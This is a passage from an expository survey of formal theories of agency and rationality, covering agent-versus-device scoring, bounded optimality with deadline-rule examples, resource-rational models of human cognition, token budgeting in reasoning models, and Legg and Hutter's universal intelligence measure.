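| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changes from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
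| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

A difference of 6.85, as for the straight path to the magenta balloon, means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. In the fifth row, the agent description allows the goal to change. If it didn't, its score would be 92.14, and the device description would be better.

The last row shows a weakness of considering only these two kinds of explanation. The method gives a probability of 92% that the random walker is a device, but a predictor that gave each of the four directions an equal chance would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

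The same scoring can deal with both trivial explanations. If every history has a utility of zero, every action is equally good, so the agent description predicts no better than chance. A utility function tailored to the path predicts it perfectly, but a prior that favours short descriptions gives that function very little weight. Neither utility function was among the four goals in the experiment, and the experimenters chose the paths themselves. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the only tests were in small gridworlds.

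Extending the method to all computable devices creates another problem, because a device can then contain an entire planning program. The program adds a fixed length to the device description, so however complicated an agent's behaviour is, the device description is never longer than the agent description by more than that fixed length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising the time a device takes to compute its outputs, which would greatly weaken this effect.

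### Attributing beliefs as well as goals

Orseau and colleagues' method compares two descriptions to see which fits better. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat them as compatible explanations of the same behaviour. An observer may attribute to a system any environment and goal for which its behaviour is optimal, even if that environment isn't the real one. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and usually has many. McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents, even in principle.

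The beliefs that fit a system's behaviour can be surprising. Suppose a robot has two copies of a letter and delivers one per day, to house A or house B. The addressee has a 60% chance of living in A and a 40% chance of living in B, and the robot never finds out whether it has succeeded. It should go to A first and then to B. On the second day, its percepts still favour A, but its choice matters only if the first delivery failed, in which case the addressee lives in B. So we can describe the robot as having become certain that the addressee lives in B, though it has seen no evidence of this. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating *value-laden filtering*. They prove that if an attributed environment and goal fit an optimal policy at one step, they still fit at the next step after being updated in this way.

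### Success in changed circumstances

Both approaches start from what a system does in a given setting. Another is to consider what it would do if the setting changed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that produced it does count as an agent. Likewise, a training process can be an agent even if the fixed policy it produces is not. The robot that always drives left isn't an agent either, even though it perfectly maximises a utility function.

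Kenton and colleagues represent the system as a network of causes and effects and propose experiments on this network to find the agents. The result depends on which variables the researcher includes.

Competence across many goals can reveal something about what a system has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from an agent's policy alone. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

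- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current one in full.
- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent takes a goal as an input. For every goal in a broad class, up to some length n, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

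The observer recovers the probabilities by giving the agent goals that offer a choice. Suppose sucking cleans a square with probability 0.8, and dirt returns often enough for the robot to keep trying. The observer tells the robot either to move left first and then succeed on at most k of its next 100 attempts to clean, or to move right first and then succeed on more than k. An optimal robot picks the more likely alternative. It moves right for every k up to 79 and left from 80 onward, so the observer can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.8. An imperfect robot may switch at a slightly different point. The theorem bounds the resulting error, and the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the goal length n increases.

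This doesn't work for an agent that is competent only at single-step goals. Its choices may reveal which action is most likely to reach a state, but not how likely the action is to reach it.

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent has a separate component that represents the world. A giant lookup table with the right entries for every goal would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the observer could recover the same probabilities from the table. The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that is good at only one task, such as the reflex vacuum cleaner, or directly to environments that the agent only partly observes. But it connects a demanding kind of competence to knowledge of the environment, which the mere existence of a utility function doesn't.

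### Choosing a frame

All these tests require a decision about what to count. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this decision is unavoidable. They start from an existing definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

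The boundary between a system and its surroundings depends on where we draw it. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick that we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The source of an action depends on which causal variables we choose, as in Kenton and colleagues' definition. Goals are too easy to find, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20°. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A reflex agent changes its action when its percept changes, but the rule that connects them stays the same.

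The argument is philosophical, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues leave a formal definition of reference frames to future work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. An object's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose one, the speed is a matter of fact. Some frames for agency are also more useful than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which would bring the approach close to Dennett's.

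The formalism doesn't distinguish the agent from its environment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent as a policy that may be random, and an environment as the same kind of function, except that it returns percepts instead of actions. If we swap the names of the two sets of signals, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa. The vacuum cleaner's room, for example, then receives "suck" as its percept and responds with [A, Clean] as its action. We could also write down a utility function that the room maximises.

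The same paper tentatively suggests, as a minimal criterion, that a system is an agent if and only if it has some *plasticity* and some *empowerment*. Plasticity measures how much a system's past percepts can influence its actions, and empowerment measures how much its actions can influence its future percepts. A clock unaffected by its surroundings has no plasticity, so it isn't an agent by this standard. However, the paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. So if the vacuum cleaner meets the criterion, the room does too. To count only the vacuum cleaner as an agent, we need a further condition, such as requiring that a simple goal predicts the system's behaviour well.

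### Language models with tools

A language model takes a prompt and returns a response. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an AI agent as a system that runs such a model in a persistent loop, accumulating state and interacting with its environment. In the textbook's terms, the percepts are the user's messages and the tool results, and the actions are replies and tool calls. The agent program is the model together with the code that runs the loop, so the agent function belongs to the whole system. This function is usually random because the model samples its responses. The program may also lack access to the full history. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, mention the finite context window, which limits how much text a model can process at once. When the history exceeds that limit, the surrounding code has to drop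 or summarise part of it. Foster argues that these agents differ from earlier software because they generate plans at run time instead of following a policy that a developer wrote in advance. This difference is important in practice, but it doesn't require a new formalism, because the user's request is part of the percept sequence and the agent function already assigns probabilities to the actions that follow it.

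Maximising some utility does not settle whether a system pursues a goal. Benthall and Clark observe that chatbots trained on user approval already count as agents under the standard definition based on maximising reward, and that there are "many trivial ways to satisfy a Bellman equation", the equation that characterises optimal behaviour in reinforcement learning. The boundary between agent and environment is also a matter of choice. If a system keeps notes in a file, we can treat the file as part of the agent's memory or as part of the environment, in which case writing a note is an action and reading it back is a percept.

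## What is the best an agent can do with limited time and memory?

A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest expected utility, even if no machine can compute its actions in time. For chess, and for most tasks outside a laboratory, no machine can. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare four standards that a designer of intelligent systems could aim for:

| Standard | An agent meets it if | Main difficulty |
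| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect rationality | it always takes the action with the highest expected utility | choosing an action takes time |
| Calculative rationality | it eventually returns the action that was best when it started computing | the answer may come too late |
| Metalevel rationality | it finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision | finding that combination also takes time |
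| Bounded optimality | it runs the best program that its machine can run | someone has to find the program |

### From perfect rationality to bounded optimality

Much AI research has aimed at calculative rationality, in the hope that faster algorithms would make the programs quick enough to be useful. A calculatively rational chess program chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An essay in the online magazine Edge gives an everyday example. Deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't very useful if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

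One response is to treat computation as something the agent chooses, weighing its benefits against the time and memory it uses. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality, and it corresponds to metalevel rationality in the table. A type II chess program with a time limit for each move would examine the lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find in that time. But selecting those lines can be harder than choosing the move.

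Adding another level of reasoning to make that selection leads to a regress. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) sets out a version of the argument by the economist Reinhard Selten:

1. An agent has limited time and faces an unfamiliar problem, for which it has no ready-made method.
2. It must therefore decide how to divide its time among ways of solving the problem. This is a second problem, and it has no ready-made method either.
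3. Deciding how to spend time on the second problem is a third problem, and so on.
4. Each problem may be simpler than the one before, but each takes at least some minimum time ε. Infinitely many of them can't fit into a finite time.

The argument needs a minimum time for each level, because if each level took half as long as the one before, the total would be finite. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* presents the argument as a proof that optimising is logically impossible in this situation. The argument does show that an agent can't optimise every choice about how to choose before it acts, but it doesn't show that all programs are equally good. Every program takes some steps without first deliberating about them, and some programs get better results than others.

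Bounded optimality compares programs rather than individual actions. Russell (2017) argues in *Defining Intelligence* that rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because it amounts to asking what to do when you can't calculate what to do. We can only ask which configuration of the system would do best on average.

The term "bounded optimality" resembles *bounded rationality*, an older and broader idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced that term when he argued for replacing the perfectly rational agent of economics with one that has realistic information and computing power. Simon mostly studied *satisficing*, which means searching until an option meets a preset level of aspiration. Russell and Subramanian think this describes many real decision-makers but doesn't provide a general standard for designing an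 agent. Under bounded optimality, the designer still maximises, but over a different set of options.

### Feasible agent functions

A program *l* running on an architecture M implements an agent function, Agent(*l*, M). The *feasible* functions for M are all those that some program implements:

Feasible(M) = {Agent(*l*, M) : *l* is a program that M can run}.

Far fewer agent functions are feasible on a given machine than are computable. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the action it assigns to each percept sequence. It is feasible only if some program running on that machine returns each action at the right time step.

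A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

*l*_opt = argmax V(Agent(*l*, M)), over all programs *l* that M can run,

where V is the expected utility over the designer's set of environments, as before. The only change from perfect rationality is that the maximum now covers feasible functions instead of all functions.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with a personal computer that plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. A program that searched every line of play to the end could choose the best move, but only after its time had run out. It would lose on time, and its agent function wouldn't be the perfectly rational one.

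Suppose the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, so the machine can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess. But the set is finite, so at least one program has the best expected score under tournament conditions, even though nobody knows which.

The vacuum world is small enough that we can find the best program. Consider a robot that starts in a random square, loses a point for each move, has no memory, and can't choose at random. A program that has it leave one particular square when that square is clean, but stay in the other, is bounded-optimal. The program isn't perfectly rational, because a robot with memory does better.

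Limited memory can also change how agents treat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If unbounded players repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds, defection is their only equilibrium strategy. Russell and Subramanian describe a theorem by Abraham Neyman in which each player is a machine with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

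### Working against a deadline

To show that designers can construct bounded-optimal agents, Russell and Subramanian study simple programs that consist of a fixed sequence of rules. Each rule has a running time and a *quality*, the expected utility of the action it recommends. The machine runs the rules in order until it receives a deadline signal or reaches the end of the sequence. It then takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has completed.

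In their example there are three rules:

- a quick rule, with quality 0.2 and a running time of 2 seconds
- a medium rule, with quality 0.5 and a running time of 5 seconds
- a slow rule, with quality 0.7 and a running time of 7 seconds

The deadline is equally likely to come at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine has not completed any rule by then, it scores nothing.

Suppose the program runs all three in order. It completes the quick rule at 2 seconds and the medium rule at 7. The slow rule would finish at 14, after the last possible deadline. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5 and after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, so the expected score is

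0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The table gives this score and those of some other programs. The last column shows what happens if the quick rule has a quality of 0.3 instead.

| Program | Quick rule has quality 0.2 | Quick rule has quality 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |
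| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.30 |

With the original numbers, running the quick rule before the medium one doesn't change the score. It gives the agent something to fall back on for five seconds, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but it also delays the medium rule by two seconds, which subtracts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. These cancel because each rule's quality is proportional to its running time. If the first few seconds of computation are worth more than later ones, as in the last column, starting with the quick rule raises the score.

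The four standards also lead to different scores in the original example. Running only the slow rule comes closest to calculative rationality, because that rule gives the best decision if it has time to finish, and it scores 0.21. The bounded-optimal programs score 0.25. A metalevel-rational agent would always run the best rule for the deadline it was about to face, without spending time choosing it, and would score 0.37, but no sequence of these rules can achieve this. An agent that could act on the slow rule's recommendation immediately would score 0.7, and a perfectly rational agent would score at least as high.

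Two theorems cover the simpler cases:

- **Fixed deadline.** If the agent must act by a known time, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish by then. For a deadline of 6 seconds, that is the medium rule.
- **Fixed time cost.** If there is no deadline but each second costs c, the best program is the single rule with the highest value of q − ct, where q is its quality and t its running time. At a cost of 0.05 per second, the slow rule is best, with a net value of 0.35.

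Extra rules are useless in both cases because the agent acts on only one recommendation. They become useful when the deadline is uncertain. At least one optimal sequence then runs its rules in order of increasing quality, so with n rules there are at most 2ⁿ sequences to consider. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best one in time proportional to n² times the total running time of the rules. If the deadline is exponentially distributed, the time is proportional to just n².

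### The mail sorter

They apply this to a simulated machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. The machine must sort each letter or send it to a reject bin before the next one arrives, which happens at a random time. It can run any of 40 neural networks, which take from 1 to 40 time units. A network that takes t units reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), so the first few units improve accuracy the most.

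Russell and Subramanian compared the optimal sequence of networks with three programs that each ran a single network: the best one, one that finished before the next letter arrived in 50% of cases, and one that did so in 90%. The optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters per minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher. When letters arrived more slowly, its advantage came from rejecting fewer of them. Making the arrival times more variable had little effect on the sequence, but the best single network fell further behind.

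The 7% gain required no extra hardware, but the accuracy curve was an assumption. The sequence is also optimal only among programs that run these networks one after another and pick the best completed answer. A program whose later networks reused the work of earlier ones might do better.

The method also requires the designer to know how good each rule is, but Russell and Subramanian prove that a program built from learned rules can still come close to the optimum. If each learned rule is within ε of the best possible rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within δ of the truth, then the program's expected utility is at most ε + 2δ below that of the bounded-optimal program. They leave learning the deadline distribution to future work.

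### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Even a small change to the machine can change the exact optimum. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors when they compare algorithms. They care whether the time to sort n items grows in proportion to n log n or to n², but not whether one machine is twice as fast as another.

Russell and Subramanian define *asymptotic bounded optimality* in the same spirit. Let V*(*l*, M, n) be the lowest score that program *l* gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Then *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program *l*′ and every n above n₀,

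V*(*l*, kM, n) ≥ V*(*l*′, M, n),

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. So a program meets this standard if, in sufficiently complex environments, it needs only a constant-factor speedup to match the worst-case score of any rival on the original machine. If the task is simply to output a correct answer as soon as possible, the definition is equivalent to the usual one for an optimal algorithm.

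The weaker standard makes it possible to build a single program for many kinds of time pressure. The program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. This takes at most four times as long as running the right program from the start:

1. Suppose the right program needs t seconds, and D is the first deadline in the series that is at least t. Then D is less than 2t.
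2. The programs up to and including the one for D take at most D + D/2 + D/4 + …, which is less than 2D.
3. The total is therefore less than 4t.

On a machine four times as fast, this *universal* program has an answer by every deadline at least as good as the bounded-optimal program's on the original machine. With the three rules above, it first runs nothing, then runs the quick rule twice, then the slow rule. It scores about 0.55 on the faster machine, compared with 0.25 for the bounded-optimal program on the original. A program designed for the faster machine would score about 0.58, so in this case being general lowers the score only slightly.

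The universal program still needs a stopping condition, either a signal at the deadline or a target quality set in advance. The definition also places no limit on k, and a program that needs a machine a billion times faster is of little practical use. Russell and Subramanian accept this and say they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

### How the best program depends on the assumptions

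With the original three rules, the program that runs the quick rule and then the medium one is bounded-optimal. On a machine twice as fast, it scores 0.375, but the slow rule alone scores 0.455. Russell and Subramanian speculate, without proof, that good designs will be stable over a fairly wide range of machines, unless the machine is so small that minor changes alter the best design or so powerful that it can compute the perfectly rational action.

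The best program also depends on the distribution of environments, which the designer has to supply. If all the deadlines actually fall between 0 and 4 seconds, the medium rule alone scores 0, although it tied for first place when they ranged from 0 to 10. The quick rule followed by the medium one scores 0.1. A designer who isn't sure about the deadlines has a good reason to prefer the second program, but the scores will reflect that reason only if the distribution includes this uncertainty.

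A bounded-optimal program can also make obvious mistakes, so it's hard to tell from individual decisions whether an agent meets the standard. In a lookup table, a designer can correct one row without affecting the others, but in a program with limited memory, correcting one decision can make others worse. For example, code that handles one rare chess position may take up space that would be more useful for something else.

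In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) compares systems over a range of budgets instead of fixing one machine. He defines a system's *grasp* as the performance it can reach at each budget of work, with a fixed limit on the information it receives about the task. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system performs at least as well at every budget. Sometimes neither dominates, as when one chess engine plays better with little computation and another plays better with a lot. A designer choosing between the engines must still decide which budgets matter.

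### Finding the best program

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) argue in *Computational Rationality* that a bounded-optimal agent doesn't have to find the best program itself, which might seem as impossible as calculating the best action. They distinguish the computation needed to find the program from the computation needed to run it. The agent only has to run the program, which evolution, learning or a programmer can find in advance.

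This prevents Selten's regress inside the agent, but the designer may still face an infeasible search. Nobody could test all 2^(2^26) chess programs. Russell and Subramanian cite John Binder's proof that, even for sequences of rules, any algorithm that can only look up the probability of a deadline by a given time needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a general search for improvements can be impossible, even in principle, when programs have no time limit. It also shows that an exhaustive search works and always halts if it can compute in advance how long to test each program and how many programs to consider. A designer with a finite machine, a fixed lifetime and a finite set of simulated environments can compute both limits. The best program is then computable, but finding it may take far longer than anyone can wait.

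Bounded optimality moves much of the difficulty from the agent to its designer. This helps if the program will make millions of decisions after the designer has finished searching for it. It helps less if the agent has to improve its own program while acting, because both activities then compete for the same time and memory. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that a learning agent with too small a program may have no stable best configuration, in which case it would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

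### Choosing what to compute

A bounded-optimal program may still contain reasoning about what to compute. Russell calls this *rational metareasoning*, which means doing the computations that should improve the decision most quickly. A chess player, for example, shouldn't spend time planning how to win after a bad reply the opponent is unlikely to make.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a simple version of the rule. Let V(s) be the expected utility of stopping in state s with the best answer so far, let s′ be the state after one more unit of computation, and let κ be the cost of that unit. The value of continuing is

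E[V(s′) − V(s) | s] − κ,

and the agent should continue if this is positive.

Looking only one unit ahead can make an agent give up too soon. In the deadline example, the slow rule has a net value of 0.35 if each second subtracts 0.05. But its first second produces no recommendation, so the formula gives −0.05 and the agent stops immediately. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a more accurate approach that treats deliberation as a sequence of decisions and credits each computation for the later ones it makes possible. Solving that problem exactly also takes computation, so a program has to approximate in practice.

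### Bounded optimality as a theory of the mind

Psychologists use the same mathematics to explain behaviour. Lewis and colleagues call their approach *computational rationality*. A researcher specifies an environment, a utility function and a model of the mind's limits, derives the best program, and compares its behaviour with people's, without assuming that people did any optimising themselves.

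In one example from Lewis and colleagues, participants responded aloud to a tone and pressed a button in response to a visual pattern. They earned more for fast responses but lost points for responding in the wrong order. People are slower at the second of two such tasks, and many researchers had taken this as a sign that the mind can select only one response at a time. Lewis and colleagues describe the best programs for two model minds, one with this bottleneck and one without. Both programs produced the delay, so the delay alone isn't evidence of a bottleneck. But the model with the bottleneck predicted people's response times significantly better.

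In another experiment, participants looked along a row of six four-letter strings and decided whether all of them were words. When the payments favoured accuracy over speed, people looked at each string for longer, as the model predicted. The predictions became worse when the researchers removed the model's delays in planning and making eye movements, even though they chose the noise level that best fitted each version of the model. Limits on eye control therefore seem to help explain the behaviour.

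A third example shows how much can depend on the choice of environment and utility function. Four cards show A, K, 7 and 2, and participants must say which ones they would turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The correct answer is A and 2. In one study, only 4% of participants chose this pair, while 46% chose A and 7.

Using an analysis by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, Lewis and colleagues calculate the expected information from each choice, assuming that people are adapted to a world in which the two properties in a rule are either rare or common:

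| Cards | Properties rare (10%) | Properties common (60%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and 7 | 36.43 | 46.34 |
| A and 2 | 30.29 | 86.31 |

The popular answer is best if people want information and the properties are rare. If the properties are common, or if people only want to check the rule, choosing A and 2 is better.

This explanation is plausible, but a researcher who can choose the environment, the utility function and the mind's limits can make a lot of behaviour look optimal. Lewis and colleagues guard against this by deriving the best program from utility alone, without fitting it to the behaviour. They also propose checking whether the predictions get worse when the researcher removes the assumed limits or the special environment. They accept that experiments can falsify particular models within the framework, but not the framework itself.

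Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths develop a closely related approach, *resource rationality*, in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They argue that it can reconcile the mind's impressive abilities with people's apparent irrationality, because a shortcut that sometimes causes errors may still be the best use of limited resources. Russell similarly says that, "if you make enough assumptions", people's mistakes can result from a program that suits human hardware well.

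*Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models human sequence learning as a search for a short program that generates the sequence. The model puts separate limits on memory and on how much processing the search can do. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that resource-rational models generally take the mind's limits as given and use them to predict behaviour. These models don't address which procedures a limited mind could carry out.

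### Language models with a limited budget

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step uses computation, so these models also face a trade-off between better answers and less computation. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes excessive reasoning as a failure of resource-rational metareasoning and adds a separate controller that decides during a run whether more reasoning is worthwhile.

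Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models can divide a budget between tasks. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points for each question visible and a single token budget for the whole exam. A model could answer in any order and skip questions. The table shows how strongly three features of a question were correlated with the number of tokens spent on it, on a scale from −1 to 1:

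| Feature | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| More points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on the later ones, almost regardless of how many points each question was worth. The five open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. Telling the models to plan made them spread their tokens more evenly, but it didn't make them focus on the questions worth the most points.

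These models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models may do better. The models may also still be well adapted to the tasks they trained on. If developers mostly train a model on one question at a time, it gets little practice at giving up on one question to save tokens for another. In Lewis and colleagues' terms, the exam may differ from the environment that shaped the program.

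Developers can also add explicit metareasoning around an existing model. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that reasons about which work to do next, using three frontier models on four benchmarks. The agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it often kept improving with larger budgets after direct control had levelled off. This may be partly because it used more of its token budget, and not only because it used tokens more wisely. It also reused earlier results and judged its own answers more reliably.

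## How does a theory of acting well become a measure of intelligence?

A designer who uses perfect rationality or bounded optimality must first choose a task. The vacuum cleaner's three-line program is perfectly rational in a world of two squares where moving is free, but nobody would call it intelligent, because it is useless anywhere else. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) keep the mathematics of expected utility but remove the choice of task. They informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then formalize each part of that phrase. An agent's *universal intelligence* is its expected reward summed over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

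Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, draw their informal definition from psychology. They quote six definitions of human intelligence, such as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Most of these describe an individual that interacts with something outside itself (an agent and its environment), succeeds at something (a goal) and copes with situations it couldn't fully anticipate (a range of environments rather than a single known one).

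Existing intelligence tests don't work for machines because they rely on too many assumptions about the test subject. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it isn't an absolute measure. Some IQ test tasks, such as remembering a list of digits, are trivial for a computer. A program made of separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies might also earn a respectable IQ but be nearly useless outside the test. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in typed conversation, measures how human the machine seems instead of how intelligent it is. One judge mistook a person for a machine, explaining that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

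### Moving the goal into the environment

The agent has to know what its goal is. If the designer builds the goal in, each agent has only one. Explaining the goal in words would limit the measure to agents that understand language. Legg and Hutter therefore use the method that people use with animals, which is to reward the right behaviour. Each percept has two parts, an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The interaction history runs

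o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ …,

where o, r and a are observations, rewards and actions. A policy π gives the probability of each action after any such history, and an environment μ gives the probability of each percept.

Every agent now has the same goal, to collect reward, but the task can be anything because the environment determines what earns reward. A tester can set a new task just by writing a new environment. The drawback is that the test mixes two abilities, solving the task and finding out what the task is. Researchers who study animals have the same difficulty.

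Legg and Hutter's example is the *Two Coins game*. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The expected reward per round is therefore 1/2 for guessing one head and 1/4 for guessing either zero or two.

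The best guess changes if the coins are biased enough. If each lands heads with probability p, the chance of two heads is p² and the chance of exactly one is 2p(1 − p), so guessing two is better once p is above 2/3. With p = 0.8, the chances are 0.64 and 0.32. A player who always guesses one head is optimal in the fair game but gets, on average, only half the possible reward when p = 0.8. A player who keeps count and adapts can do reasonably well in both games.

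### Why the total reward can't exceed 1

Comparing agents also requires a way to weigh early rewards against later ones. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. A second explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has earned 90 and the second 36, but the second overtakes the first after 640 cycles. With a constant discount factor γ, the second agent is better if γ is above about 0.998.

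Legg and Hutter didn't want a measure that depends on a number somebody has to choose. Any fixed discount factor also limits how far ahead it is worth planning, and for every limit some task needs a longer view. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Their solution is to drop the discount factor and admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value of policy π in environment μ is then simply

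V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1.

The Two Coins game as described breaks this rule, because it pays up to a dollar per round forever. It needs a payment schedule, and different schedules make different environments. Suppose a right guess in round k pays 2⁻ᵏ. With fair coins, always guessing one head then scores 1/2 on average. With the biased coins, a player who needs ten rounds to notice the bias scores about 0.32, hardly more than one who never notices, because almost all the money is paid in the first ten rounds. If a right guess instead pays 1/1,000 in each of 1,000 rounds, the same player scores about 0.64. Both versions count towards the measure, so the preference between early and late rewards now depends on how much weight each version gets.

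### Which environments count, and for how much?

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment with capped rewards. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each percept. The outcomes can still be random. For example, no program can predict the results of future coin tosses, but a very short one can state that heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2. Legg and Hutter argue that computability is a mild restriction, since a computer with enough time could simulate, in this sense, any process that the known laws of physics describe.

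There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. For example, the expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the data, but we would regard 10 as the intelligent one.

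An agent that prefers simple hypotheses can still be unlucky. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. "Yes" has earned the player the money every time, so any sensible player says "yes" to the 13th note, and the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have survived. Like the pedestrian hit by the falling cargo door, the player chose rationally and lost. The weights are meant to reward good reasoning only on average.

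Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings can't be compressed much, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs of under n − 10 bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits. Similarly, the complexity K(μ) of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

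Each environment then gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so every additional bit halves it. An environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024. The reference machine uses programs of which none is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. (Changing the reference machine changes the weights, which can affect how agents compare.)

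An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. An environment with intricate rules is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. But a few lines of code can choose two large random primes, show the agent their product and reward it for finding the factors, which is extremely hard. The measure therefore gives fairly high weight to some hard problems.

Legg and Hutter also use unequal weights to answer an objection based on the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, these theorems show that no method beats any other when results are averaged uniformly over all problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it isn't a uniform average. For example, suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 for going left and another gives a reward of 1 for going right. With equal weights, going left and going right have the same total. If the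 weights are 1/8 and 1/16 respectively, going left scores higher.

### The formula and its parent

Putting these parts together, the universal intelligence of policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

summed over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Compare this with Russell and Subramanian's value of an agent function over a set of possible environments:

V(f) = Σ p(E) U(effects(f, E)).

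The two formulas have the same form. Each multiplies an agent's score in an environment by a weight and adds up the results.

| | Russell and Subramanian | Legg and Hutter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | agent function f | policy π, which may be random |
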